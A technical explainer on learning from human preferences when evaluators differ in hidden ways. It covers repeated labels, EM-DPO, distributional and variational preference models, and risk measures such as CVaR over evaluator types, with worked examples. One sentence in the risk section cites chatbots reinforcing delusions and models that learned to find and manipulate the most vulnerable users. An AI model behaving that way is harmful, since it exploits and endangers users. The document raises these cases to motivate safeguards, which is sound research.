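Ordinary DPO keeps only σ(Δ̄), the sigmoid of the average reward difference. In a small simulation with three types of user, it favoured a compromise between them, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward. The approximation becomes less reliable as users' reward differences move further apart.

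### How many repetitions are enough

With m labels from one evaluator on one pair, the data record how many times that person chose A. The probability of each count is a polynomial in p of degree at most m. The labels therefore determine only the first m moments of p's distribution, E[p] through E[p^m].

The first few moments of the distribution of preference probabilities across people may not show how badly a response does with its worst evaluators. Suppose that in one population, half the people prefer A with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2. In another, 64% choose A with probability 0.5, 18% always choose A and 18% always choose B. The first three moments are the same, so data with up to three labels per person have the same distribution in both populations, even though A's lowest win rate is 0.2 in the first and 0 in the second. Four labels per person can distinguish the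 populations, but the difference is small. In the first, 41% of people give the same answer all four times, compared with 44% in the second.

Assumptions can reduce the number of labels needed. If the developer knows that there are at most two types, three labels per person are enough to find both types' probabilities and their shares of the population. The assumption rules out the second population above, which has three types. Without the assumption, the moments still limit how bad the worst outcomes can be, which bounds risk measures such as CVaR.

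Aiyer and Shao study how many repetitions per user and task it takes to rank language models by average utility. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user follows Bradley-Terry with a known amount of noise. If g is the smallest difference in average utility between any two models, the number of repetitions must grow in proportion to log(1/g), so each halving of g adds a roughly constant number. They also give algorithms that need no more repetitions than this rate requires.

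The logarithm comes from a series for the log-odds, which under Bradley-Terry are proportional to the difference in utility:

log(p / (1 − p)) = Σ (pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ) / k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

The term pᵏ is the probability that A wins k comparisons in a row, which can be estimated from k labels by the same person. Since utilities are bounded, p stays away from 0 and 1, so the terms shrink exponentially and stopping after d of them causes only a small error.

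One of Aiyer and Shao's estimators uses the consistency of a person's choices to measure how much they care. A person who chooses A in W of d comparisons contributes a score of H(W) − H(d − W), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and H(0) = 0. With one comparison per person, the score is 1 or −1, so the method counts votes. With three, a person who chooses A every time contributes 1.83, while one who chooses it twice contributes only 0.5.

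This estimator can be slow to reach the correct ranking. In the earlier example, where 70% of people prefer y by one point and 30% prefer y' by three points, it wrongly ranks y first until each person gives at least eight labels, even with unlimited people.

Aiyer and Shao also give an algorithm that chooses the number of repetitions at random for each user and gives extra weight to the rare long runs. The average number of repetitions stays constant however small g is, and was between 1 and 2.24 in one set of simulations. This keeps the total number of answers manageable, but a few users must still answer the same question many times, and most visitors to LM Arena would not do that.

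### Offering three responses instead of two

Another remedy needs only one answer per person. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that choices among three or more responses can reveal differences between people that choices between two cannot. They assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, v · ψ(x, y), where ψ lists the features and the weights v differ from person to person.

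If half the population has weights v and the other half has −v, every comparison of two responses splits evenly, just as it would if nobody cared about any feature. With one feature and three responses whose values are 1, 0 and −1, an indifferent population picks each response a third of the time. If half the people instead have a weight of 3 and half have −3, the two extreme responses each get 47.6% of the choices and the middle one gets 4.7%. Comparisons of two responses could not show that the middle response is nobody's favourite.

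The general result is a theorem from econometrics that Fox and colleagues published in 2012. With unlimited users, it identifies the whole distribution of v from one choice per user, under these conditions:

- Choices follow the extension of Bradley-Terry to several options, with rewards linear in the features.
- Each choice is among at least three options.
- The moments of the size of v are finite and do not grow too fast (the Carleman condition, which normal, uniform and exponential distributions satisfy).
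- The features of each option take values throughout an open set that contains zero.
- The weights v are independent of the features, so different kinds of people do not see systematically different prompts or responses.

These conditions are hard to meet for language models. A short list of known features rarely captures what people value in a piece of text, and the independence condition fails when users write their own prompts. Paid annotators who receive prompts at random come closer to satisfying it.

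Chidambaram and colleagues note that a person's weights can also be identified by having that person compare many pairs of responses, if the comparisons vary enough to cover every feature. More features require more comparisons. Their proof also assumes that the person's probability of choosing each response is known, and a single label is not enough to determine it.

They tested the value of a third option on simulated users with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user made one choice. A method that sorts users into types predicted the preferences of each of the two opposite personalities with 58.4% accuracy when the training choices had three options, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% when they had two. Accuracy rose far more, to 76.0% and 77.3%, with training on much more data and the true personalities, w.

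### Learning a spread of scores

Some methods try to represent the hidden variable without extra data. In 2023 Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning, which gives each response a distribution of utilities instead of one score. The distribution is meant to show how the response's utility varies with that variable.

In the mean-and-variance version, the model returns a mean μ(y) and a standard deviation s(y), and treats the utility of y as normally distributed. When an evaluator prefers y to y', the loss is

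−log Φ((μ(y) − μ(y')) / √(s(y)² + s(y')²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The fraction inside Φ compares the lead in mean utility with the combined spread, so a wide spread pulls the prediction towards 50%.

The categorical version fixes a grid of utility values u₁ < u₂ < … < uₙ and returns a probability q(uᵢ | y) for each. Its loss is

−log Σᵢ Σⱼ q(uᵢ | y) q(uⱼ | y') c(uᵢ, uⱼ),

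where c is 1 if uᵢ is greater than uⱼ, one half if they are equal, and 0 otherwise. This version can represent a response that some people love and others hate, which a normal distribution cannot.

Anonymous labels can carry some information about spread when several responses are compared. In the earlier example, where half the population scored y₃ at 6 and the other half at 0, y₃ tied with y₂ but beat the much weaker y₁ less often than y₂ did. A wide distribution of scores for y₃ would explain this pattern, but so would a population in which everyone found y₃ hard to judge, and the method cannot distinguish the two.

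To measure the effect of the hidden variable on a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt the r² statistic from regression:

r² = Var[μ(y)] / (Var[μ(y)] + E[s(y)²]),

with the variance and the average taken over responses. A value near 1 means that the responses themselves account for most of the variation in utility, and a low value means that the hidden variable matters a lot. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the mean-and-variance version gave 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 for the two combined. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both detected the hidden labelling criterion without being told about it. However, the two versions gave very different values for the same data, so r² is useful for comparing datasets under one version but not as an absolute measure.

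Both losses treat the utilities of the two responses as independent draws, although the same evaluator, with one value of w, judges both. Suppose that half the readers are experts and half are novices. Response y is worth 11 to experts and 1 to novices, and y' is worth 10 to experts and 0 to novices, so everyone prefers y. If the method had the correct distribution for each response, it would compare a novice's utility for y with an expert's utility for y' a quarter of the time, and so predict that y wins only 75% of comparisons. To fit the labels, it has to make the distributions narrower than they are. It therefore misses variation that raises or lowers both utilities together.

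Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when the method recovers the true distributions. They recommend using it to find responses that deserve a closer look, and use the low end of each distribution to make a reward model more cautious about jailbreaks. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a more recent method, MixDPO (2026), which instead learns how sensitivity to preferences is distributed across the population. Neither approach identifies which evaluator holds which view.

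### Sorting evaluators into types

Labels with anonymous evaluator IDs make it possible to group people by how they choose. Chidambaram and colleagues first released a method for this, EM-DPO, in May 2024. It uses expectation-maximization, a standard algorithm for data with a hidden variable, to train one policy for each of K assumed types of evaluator.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. In the expectation step, it calculates the probability that evaluator i belongs to type k, given that evaluator's labels and the current policies:

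γ(i, k) ∝ η(k) · Π P(choice | type k),

where η(k) is the estimated share of type k and the product runs over all of evaluator i's choices. In the maximization step, it sets each η(k) to the average of γ(i, k) over evaluators, and trains each type's policy by DPO with every evaluator's labels weighted by γ(i, k). It then repeats both steps. The policies must start out different, because identical ones would give every evaluator the same probabilities and never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues start from a rough clustering of the evaluators.

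In the running example, suppose the types' preferences are known. Before any labels are collected, an evaluator has a 70% chance of being type 1. If they choose A over B, the expectation step raises this to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03), or 95%, and if they also choose A over C, it rises to 99%. Choosing B over C leaves the probability unchanged, since both types make that choice equally often. A few labels on comparisons where the types disagree therefore reveal more about an evaluator's type than many labels on comparisons where they agree.

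If each evaluator labels only one pair of responses, EM-DPO still runs, but nothing links one choice to another, so the types it finds may be arbitrary. The limits above therefore still apply. EM-DPO also requires choosing the number of types, K, can settle on a poor solution and, unlike *MiCRo*, assumes that type is unrelated to prompt.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on survey answers from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 questions per simulated user. EM-DPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO for Britain (71.0% against 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7% against 75.4%), but less accurate for Indonesia (71.5% against 73.2%) and Mexico (74.7% against 75.4%). Separating the countries therefore improved the prediction of choices modestly at best, though EM-DPO gave larger margins between preferred and rejected answers in all four countries.

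A policy may fit the labels it was trained on even if they came from annotators of the wrong type, which would make the sorting of annotators into types look too certain. *BA-DPO* (2026), which runs EM-DPO as a baseline, guards against this by splitting each annotator's votes in half, training on one half and using the other to update the type probabilities. It swaps the halves each round.

Other recent methods use the same algorithm with a different hidden variable. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the probability that each label is correct, and sets an annotator's reliability to the average of these probabilities over their labels. This is sensible if disagreement comes from carelessness. But if a minority really has different preferences, the method will tend to rate its members as unreliable and discount their labels. EM-DPO is meant to give these people their own policy instead. The choice between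 these models depends partly on whether one interprets disagreement as error or as a difference in preferences, and a good fit to the data does not settle which interpretation is right.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) applies expectation-maximization to data that often lack repeated labels for the same pair. It draws the two responses from different language models and uses the asymmetry between them to identify its model of user behaviour. Known structure in the data can sometimes replace repeated labels, but the result is only as reliable as the assumptions about that structure.

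Knowing the types also helps a developer who wants just one policy. Shirali and colleagues consider a dataset in which an annotator of each type labels every pair. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds that they all prefer y to y', rather than all prefer y' to y, equal the exponential of the sum of their reward differences. Training only on unanimous cases, with a suitable change of scale, therefore recovers the policy that maximizes average reward. In a test with three simulated types who preferred different lengths, training on unanimous cases raised a reward model's agreement with average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%.

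Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and converges to the right answer must discard every case of disagreement. To use all the labels, they suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, and relabelling the data with the average. This is the most practical form of the argument for recovering w first, since even a developer who wants to average does better by modelling the types separately beforehand.

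### Inferring a profile from a few labels

Fixed types are too coarse if tastes vary continuously. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) represents each evaluator by a vector z that stands in for the hidden variable. A neural network encoder maps several of the evaluator's labels to a distribution q(z | labels). A reward model r(x, y, z) takes a sample of z from this distribution as an additional input.

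Training maximises

E[log P(label | x, y, y', z)] − KL(q(z | labels) ‖ p(z)),

where P is the Bradley-Terry probability under the reward for that z, and p(z) is a fixed prior distribution. The first part rewards vectors that help to predict the evaluator's choices. The penalty keeps q close to the prior unless the labels give a reason to move. This objective is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the labels, which would be too costly to compute exactly because it requires averaging over every possible z.

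For a new user, the encoder infers z from a few labels, and the policy adapts to it. The spread of q measures the remaining uncertainty about z, which helps the system select the most informative questions for that user. Distributional preference learning can show that people disagree about a response, but it cannot identify which response this user prefers.

The scale of rewards can differ widely between users, which makes it harder to train one policy for all of them. Poddar and colleagues address this by scaling the rewards with predicted win probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1. On language tasks with conflicting preferences, their reward models were 10 to 25% more accurate than those from earlier methods. The method needs several labels from each annotator, which is easy to arrange when annotators work in batches but impossible with one vote per visitor.

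### Stating the context in the input

Sometimes the developer can write the hidden variable into the reward model's input, so that it is no longer hidden. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) add a sentence or a user profile to the prompt and train the reward model to judge responses in that context.

They show how this divides up the problem. Let d(w) be the true difference in utility between two responses in context w, and d̂(w) the model's estimate. Let p(w | x) be the true probability of that context given the prompt, and p̂(w | x) the model's estimate. The error in the overall difference is at most

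Σ p(w | x) |d(w) − d̂(w)| + Σ |d̂(w)| |p(w | x) − p̂(w | x)|.

The first sum is the error in judging responses once the context is known, and the second is the error in guessing the context, which counts for more where the context makes a large difference. If a model already judges responses well in context, most of the remaining work is identifying the context, and annotators may help more by describing it than by ranking more responses.

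To test this, Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write more than 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses the preference. In one pair, the user wants an essay about pineapple on pizza, with nutritional facts in one context and an analysis of the food industry in the other. Without the context, a 7-billion-parameter reward model was right 51.0% of the time, about chance. This rose to 86.7% with a one-sentence criterion, and to 98.5% after further training on such examples.

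However, the models sometimes ignored the context. When the prompt asked for bad examples and said to rate poor responses highly, a model that followed the instruction should have disagreed with most of the original human preferences. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, the 7-billion-parameter model still agreed with 64.8% of those preferences, and GPT-4 Turbo with 39.3%. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the test is still useful.

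A profile can also come from a person's past choices. Pitis and colleagues wrote five user profiles, had GPT-4 Turbo choose responses as each user would, and then asked it to infer the profile from a sample of the choices. The trained reward model predicted the remaining choices with the following accuracy:

| Information about the user | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| Profile inferred from 2 choices | 63.7% |
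| Profile inferred from 8 choices | 69.6% |
| Profile inferred from 32 choices | 76.2% |
| True profile | 80.3% |

Thirty-two choices recovered most of the benefit of the true profile. But a language model made all the choices from a written description, and real people are probably less consistent and harder to describe. Even an accurate profile may not indicate how much of it the person wants used in an answer, as the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed.

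Recovering w is most useful when the developer can also learn its value for the person asking. Otherwise, the developer knows how each response fares with each type but must still choose one policy for all types. Chidambaram and colleagues face this choice after EM-DPO has found the types. They combine the policies to limit the largest loss that any type suffers, instead of averaging.

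## The case for placing risk on the hidden variable

When one policy has to serve every type of evaluator, a response's average win rate can hide strong rejection by a minority, as A's 0.617 does in the running example. Horwitz and colleagues think this matters because serious harm often falls on a small share of users. Their examples include chatbots that reinforced delusions and a study in which models learned to identify and manipulate the few users most vulnerable to it. Failures like these barely change an average, so Horwitz and colleagues replace it with a risk measure.

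The same argument applies when the hidden variable is a criterion instead of a person. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra point out in *RVPO* (2026) that when training averages several reward signals, a high score for correctness can make up for a critical failure on safety or formatting. They penalise variation between the signals, so that a response has to do reasonably well on all of them.

### Three risk measures

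Let Z(w) be a response's win rate among evaluators with hidden variable w, and let p(w) be the share of the population with that value. Each risk measure below reduces the distribution of Z to one number, where higher is better. We can define each measure equivalently by letting an adversary replace the population shares p with other weights q to make the response look as bad as possible. The measures differ in how freely the adversary can choose q.

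The worst case is the lowest value of Z. The adversary can put all the weight on one value of w, however rare it is.

**CVaR** (conditional value at risk) at level α is the average of Z over the worst-off fraction α of the population. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the adversary's version for losses. For win rates it becomes

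CVaR_α(Z) = min Σ q(w) Z(w), where the weights q(w) add up to one and q(w) ≤ p(w)/α.

At α = 0.5 the adversary can at most double anyone's weight, and at α = 1 it can't change the weights at all, so the result is the average. When α is no larger than a group's share, a response that does worst with that group is judged by that group alone. The developer can therefore set α to the share of the smallest group they want to protect fully.

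**Entropic risk** is

Ent_τ(Z) = −(1/τ) log E[exp(−τZ)].

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, prove that this equals

min { Σ q(w) Z(w) + (1/τ) KL(q ‖ p) }, taken over all weights q.

Under entropic risk, the adversary can choose any weights q(w), but it incurs a penalty for moving away from the true shares p(w), and this penalty shrinks as τ grows. The adversary's best choice is q(w) proportional to p(w) exp(−τZ(w)). For small τ, entropic risk is close to the average of Z minus τ/2 times its variance, so it works like a penalty on disagreement.

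Zou and colleagues also note that maximising entropic risk is the same as maximising the average of −exp(−τZ), a standard utility function for a risk-averse person. This narrows the dispute with those who favour averaging. Entropic risk still applies the same rule to everyone, but a small improvement counts for more for someone with a low win rate. At τ = 5, a slight increase in A's win rate for a person in type 2 counts about twelve times as much as the same increase for a person in type 1.

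Sign conventions for CVaR vary, which can cause mistakes. Finance usually measures losses, so its CVaR averages the largest values, and α = 0.95 often means the worst 5%. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) measures rewards, so it averages the lowest values, as here. But it takes the risk over the responses that a policy samples, so it guards against the model's own bad samples and not against disagreement between evaluators.

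Definition 1 of Horwitz and colleagues mixes the two conventions. It requires a risk measure R to fall or stay the same when outcomes improve, which suits a measure of danger, but it also requires R(Z + c) = R(Z) + c, which suits a measure of value. No function can do both, because raising every outcome by one would have to raise R by one without increasing it. This error does not affect their formulas for CVaR and entropic risk in the analysis of the game, which are consistent and use the lower tail.

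### From the oracle to a policy

Horwitz and colleagues mainly study risk over the opponent's responses. Their Appendix D adds risk over w, and builds the value of a response y to a prompt x from the preference oracle in three steps:

1. For each value of w and each opposing response y'', take the probability P(y ≻ y'' | x, w).
2. For each w, combine these probabilities across opponents drawn from μ. With an ordinary average, this gives the win rate Z(w). A risk measure R_μ would instead give extra weight to the opponents that y does badly against.
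3. Combine the results across w with a second risk measure, R_w, using the distribution of w for that prompt.

In one line,

V(y) = R_w[ R_μ[ P(y ≻ y'' | x, w) ] ].

If both risk measures are averages, V(y) is the ordinary win rate from Nash learning. If neither is an average, the order of the last two steps can change the answer. The examples below average over opponents, so all the risk is on w.

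V then takes the place of the average win rate in the equation for the policy. If the policy plays against itself, its logits satisfy

θ(y) = θ_ref(y) + V(y)/β,

where θ_ref and β are as in Nash learning, and V depends on the policy because the policy supplies the opponents.

To train a policy towards this solution, Horwitz and colleagues use the loss from identity preference optimization (IPO), a method that fits differences in log-probability directly to differences in win rate. For a pair of responses y and y', the loss is

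( log [π(y) π_ref(y') / (π(y') π_ref(y))] − (V(y) − V(y'))/β )²,

averaged over pairs drawn from a sampling distribution ρ. The logarithm measures how far training has shifted the odds of y over y' from where the reference policy had them. The other term is the shift that the risk-adjusted values call for. Squaring penalises a shift that is too small as much as one that is too large. The choice of ρ decides which pairs training corrects fastest, but not the solution, provided that the sampled pairs link all the responses.

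Risk on w is easy to add to existing code because only the target V changes. Computing V is harder because it requires win rates for different values of w.

### The running example under risk

Against an opponent that gives A, B and C equally often, the win rates under types 1 and 2 are 0.767 and 0.267 for A, 0.467 and 0.733 for B, and 0.267 and 0.500 for C. The last column of the table gives the odds of A over B in the resulting policy, relative to those in the reference policy, for β = 0.1.

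| Measure over w | A | B | C | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.617 | 0.547 | 0.337 | 2.0 |
| Entropic, τ = 1 | 0.589 | 0.539 | 0.331 | 1.6 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.267 | 1.0 |
| Entropic, τ = 5 | 0.472 | 0.517 | 0.313 | 0.64 |
| Worst case | 0.267 | 0.467 | 0.267 | 0.14 |

Under CVaR at α = 0.5, A and B tie. A's worst-off half consists of all of type 2 (30% of the population) and part of type 1 (another 20%), so its value is (0.3 × 0.267 + 0.2 × 0.767) / 0.5 = 0.467. B's worst-off half is all type 1, whose win rate is also 0.467. A ranks first when α is above 0.5, and B ranks first when α is below it. Under entropic risk, the order changes when τ is just above 3.

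The policy equation gives the odds of A over B. Under averaging, A leads B by 0.07, so the odds are exp(0.07/0.1), or about 2.0. In the worst case, A trails B by 0.2, so the odds are exp(−0.2/0.1), or about 0.14.

The adversary can choose different weights for each response. At τ = 5, it puts 84% of the weight on type 2 for A and 90% on type 1 for B. B ranks first because its win rate is 0.467 even with type 1, the type that likes it less. B is a compromise in that type 1 prefers A to B but still prefers B to C.

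The worst case also discards a lot of information. It ties A with C because both have a lowest win rate of 0.267, even though 69% of all choices favour A over C. CVaR has the same problem at α = 0.3 or below, where it equals the worst case for all three responses. Entropic risk keeps A well ahead of C at τ = 5 because it gives every group some weight.

Protecting type 2 lowers the win rate for type 1 and for the population on average. With a uniform reference policy, switching from averaging to the worst case raises type 2's win rate against the uniform opponent from 0.42 to 0.66, but lowers type 1's from 0.65 to 0.48 and the population average from 0.58 to 0.53. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the developer cares about a low win rate, and Horwitz and colleagues leave the choice of risk measure open.

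### A low win rate is not the same as great harm

In the examples that motivate Horwitz and colleagues, a few people suffer severe harm. A win rate measures only how often people prefer a response, so a mild but consistent dislike lowers it as much as a serious injury does.

The Pell Grant example shows the limits of the method. When an answer mentions the grant, 80% of students lose one point of utility and 20% gain twenty. Suppose that students always choose the answer they prefer, and that the opponent gives each of the two answers half the time. Leaving the grant out then has a win rate of 0.75 among the 80% and 0.25 among the 20%, and mentioning it has the reverse. Both answers have a lowest win rate of 0.25, but that rate applies to 80% of students if the answer mentions the grant and only 20% if it doesn't. CVaR and entropic risk therefore never rank mentioning the grant first, at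 any α or τ, and the worst-case criterion ranks the two answers equally.

Placing risk on w thus helps when a compromise is available that few people strongly reject. It does not recover how much is at stake, which comparisons hide. A developer who had measured utilities could apply the same risk measures to them. In the example, mentioning the grant would then have a worst outcome of −1, while the poorer students would lose twenty points if it were left out.

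### Self-play can favour the response already in use

The results change when the policy also serves as its own opponent. Every response has a win rate of one half against itself, whatever w is, so it carries no risk in that comparison. A rival response does carry risk if its win rate against the first depends on w. So the more often a policy gives a response, the safer that response looks.

In the running example with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, averaging over w leads to a policy that chooses A 75% of the time. Using entropic risk over w instead raises this to about 80% at τ = 1. At τ = 5, where B ranked first against the fixed opponent, self-play from a uniform start ends with a policy that chooses A about 92% of the time.

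The worst-case objective has two stable solutions, one that gives A about 95% of the time and one that gives B about 93% of the time. Training from a uniform policy leads to the solution that favours B. If the developer first trains on the average objective and then switches to the worst-case one, A already dominates and training leads to the solution that favours A. Adding protection for type 2 at that point would make type 2 worse off.

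A fixed opponent avoids this feedback. Horwitz and colleagues describe a DPO-based variant in which the reference policy is always the opponent. The result then depends on the reference policy's responses, but not on the path of training.

### What translation invariance preserves

Ordinary Nash learning needs only one model because the two players' payoffs always add up to one. Both players face the same problem, so a policy can train against itself. With risk placed on w, the payoffs no longer add up to one. In the worst case over w, A's value against B is 0.1, because of type 2, and B's value against A is also 0.1, because of type 1, so the two add up to 0.2.

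Horwitz and colleagues show that a weaker property is enough. A risk measure is translation invariant if adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the result: R(Z + c) = R(Z) + c. CVaR, entropic risk and the worst case all satisfy this. If X is the probability that the other player's response beats one's own, then one's own probability of winning is 1 − X, and

R(1 − X) = 1 + R(−X).

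One player's values are the left side of this equation, and the other's are R(−X). The two sets of values differ by one for every response. Adding the same number to all of a policy's logits leaves the policy unchanged, so both players still solve the same equation. A developer can therefore keep training one model instead of two, which matters when each has billions of parameters.

The argument extends to w, because a constant passes through the risk over opponents and then through the risk over w. However, it shows only that the two players face the same equation, not that the equation has a single solution or that training finds it.

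To guarantee a single solution and convergence to it, Horwitz and colleagues need a condition on a quantity they call λ̄. Shifting some of the policy's probability from one set of responses to another reinforces itself if it raises the values of the responses that gained probability relative to those that lost it. λ̄ measures the strongest such effect per unit of squared shift. With plain averages it is zero, since whatever one response gains against another, the other loses. If λ̄ is less than β/2, the penalty for leaving the reference policy is in effect strong enough to overcome this feedback. There is then one solution, and the extragradient algorithm, which takes a trial step before each update, approaches it at a geometric rate.

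In the running example, the worst case over w gives λ̄ of about 0.50, while β/2 is 0.05. The condition fails by a factor of ten, which is why two solutions can exist. Meeting it would require β of about 1, but the policy would then hardly respond to preferences, with the odds of A over B falling only to about 0.8 of their reference value. The condition is sufficient for a unique solution but not necessary. Entropic risk with τ = 1 and β = 0.1 also fails it, with λ̄ of at least 0.067, but still has only one solution.

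Horwitz and colleagues state that their convergence analysis applies when risk over w is added, but they do not prove this separately. Their explicit bounds on λ̄ concern risk over opponents and cover only mild risk aversion. For CVaR with β = 0.1 and preferences that span the full range from 0 to 1, the bound guarantees convergence only for α above about 0.95. In Theorem 1, they refer to a unique equilibrium for every positive β, but their proof assumes uniqueness. The two solutions above show that this assumption can fail when the calculation includes the worst case over w.

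### When nobody recorded the hidden variable

All these calculations used each type's win rate. Anonymous labels give only the average across types, but that average still limits how low the CVaR can be.

Take one opponent, and let p be the marginal preference for y over it. Let m be the average of the preference probabilities in the worst-off fraction α of evaluators, which is the CVaR. The average among everyone else is at most 1, so

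p ≤ αm + (1 − α), which gives m ≥ (p − 1 + α)/α.

Since m cannot be negative, and the worst-off group cannot do better than the population as a whole,

max(0, (p − 1 + α)/α) ≤ CVaR_α ≤ p.

*Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) gives an equivalent inequality for losses, in which the average over the worst fraction α is at most the overall average divided by α. Applied to the probability of losing, 1 − p, it gives the same lower limit.

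For A against B, p is 0.66. At α = 0.5 the lower limit is (0.66 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.32, so the CVaR lies between 0.32 and 0.66. The CVaR is 0.66 if every evaluator prefers A with probability 0.66, and 0.32 if 66% always choose A and 34% always choose B. The true value in the running example is 0.42. For α of 0.34 or less, the lower limit is zero, so the labels are consistent with any CVaR from 0 to 0.66.

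The range can be wide enough to leave the ranking undecided. Consider two populations that match every marginal preference in the running example:

- In the first, all evaluators have the same probabilities: 0.66 for A over B, 0.69 for A over C, and 0.80 for B over C.
- In the second, 66% always choose A over both others and B over C. The other 34% always choose B over A, choose A over C about 9% of the time, and choose B over C about 41% of the time.

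Against the uniform opponent, A has the higher CVaR at α = 0.5 in the first population (0.617 to 0.547), while B has the higher CVaR in the second (0.500 to 0.400). The two populations produce the same anonymous labels, so no method can determine from these labels alone which response has the higher CVaR.

A cautious developer could use the lower limit as if it were the CVaR. This would assume that every split in the labels comes from firm disagreement, so responses that people find hard to judge would look as divisive as those that some people strongly reject. The developer could instead collect information that links labels to w, such as evaluator IDs or repeated choices. The case for placing risk on w therefore depends in part on the case for recovering it.

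Some methods use evidence that is easier to collect. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds two coarse "anchor" labels to the preference data, which make it possible to identify the spread of a reward model's Gaussian scores as well as their mean. The method remained effective with half of the anchor data. Zou and colleagues note that ratings of the same response by several people are usually unavailable at scale, so they instead use the variation in a reward model's scores when its input changes slightly. They check this substitute against human disagreement on held-out data, but do not claim that their guarantees for human ratings carry over to it in full. The resulting error is small if the substitute tracks the human statistics closely, but a reward model could also be unstable on a response about which people agree.

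### Estimating risk from a few evaluators

Even when w is recorded, each prompt may have only a few evaluators. The obvious estimate applies the risk measure to the people in the sample as if they were the whole population. On average this makes a response look safer than it is, because a small sample often misses the people who would dislike it most.

When each prompt has only one evaluator, the worst case, CVaR and entropic risk all equal that evaluator's value, so on average the estimate equals the plain average win rate. A developer who applied a risk measure prompt by prompt to such data would unknowingly be averaging.

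The table shows the average estimate of the worst case in the running example when n evaluators are drawn at random, assuming each one's win rate is known exactly.

| Evaluators per prompt | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.617 | 0.547 |
| 2 | 0.512 | 0.491 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 0.474 |
| 5 | 0.351 | 0.467 |
| Whole population | 0.267 | 0.467 |

With two evaluators, B is better in the worst case, but A still comes first on average because there is a 49% chance that both evaluators belong to type 1, in which case A looks excellent. It takes three evaluators for B to come first on average, and four for it to come first under entropic risk at τ = 5.

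The bias affects the policy because it varies across responses, whereas adding the same constant to every value would leave the policy unchanged. The bias is largest for responses that divide people. For entropic risk at τ = 5, its main part is about 0.14/n for A and 0.02/n for B. Small samples therefore inflate the estimated values most for the responses that the risk measure should penalize.

Levy and colleagues prove that when outcomes lie in a fixed range, the average error in CVaR is at most proportional to 1/√(αn), where n is the number of people sampled. They also prove that the error can be this large when outcomes are yes-or-no. The bound depends on αn, the expected number of people in the sample who belong to the worst-off fraction α. With α = 0.1 and five evaluators, that number is 0.5, and the bound allows an error as large as the whole range. If outcomes vary smoothly across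 the population, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n.

Horwitz and colleagues obtain a bias proportional to 1/n for entropic risk, but their general bound grows very quickly with τ. The bound is about 0.37/n at τ = 1 and 540/n at τ = 5, for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. The actual bias in the running example is thousands of times smaller, so the bound gives little guidance on how many evaluators to recruit.

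For CVaR they report no bias, using the formula

CVaR_α(Z) = max over η of { η − E[max(η − Z, 0)]/α }.

The best η is the threshold that separates the worst-off fraction α from the rest. If the threshold is fixed in advance, the expression inside the braces is an ordinary average, which a sample estimates without bias. Usually, though, the threshold must also be estimated from the data. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014) notes that the usual estimate of such a threshold is biased, and Horwitz and colleagues acknowledge the resulting error in small samples in a footnote. With risk on w, every response to every prompt has its own threshold, which must be estimated from a handful of evaluators.

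Horwitz and colleagues also propose estimating the bias during training and subtracting it. For entropic risk, this reduces the remaining bias from order 1/n to order 1/n². But in their analysis n counts opposing responses, which a language model can generate as needed, whereas for risk on w it counts people. A correction calculated from two evaluators who both belong to type 1 would be zero, since their win rates for A are identical. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) makes a similar point about resampling the data, a common way to correct bias. The corrected estimates still tend to understate risk because the sample lacks extreme cases. The paper proposes fitting a distribution that allows for such cases and sampling from that, which again replaces missing data with an assumption.

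Momentary error has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too low. The table assumed exact win rates, but one label from one person is only a yes or a no. Treating each label as that person's true preference makes everyone look certain. With many evaluators who each compare A with B once, the estimated CVaR at α = 0.5 would settle at 0.32, the lower end of the range above, instead of the true 0.42. Recruiting more people removes the bias from missing types but not this one. Correcting it requires several labels from the same person or a model that shares information between similar people.

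## Where in the calculation the risk is applied

A response's win rate is an average over opponents, a policy's win rate is an average over its responses, and a training objective is an average over prompts. A developer who places risk on the hidden variable w must decide whether to apply the risk measure before or after each of these averages. Some methods instead apply it to the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the labels. These choices lead to different policies, even with the same risk measure and data.

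### Opponents first or evaluators first

Horwitz and colleagues combine the results across opponents for each w, and then combine those across w. They also consider the reverse order, and state that the two orders agree whenever at least one of the two risk measures is an ordinary average. A small example shows that this is wrong. Suppose that two values of w are equally likely, two opponents are equally likely, and a response y wins with these probabilities:

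| | Opponent 1 | Opponent 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| w = 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Worst w | 0 | 0 | |

Averaging over opponents first gives y a win rate of 0.5 for each w, so its worst case over w is 0.5. Taking the worst w against each opponent first gives 0 for both opponents, so the average is 0. The same loss works with either order, so the discrepancy would not show up in training.

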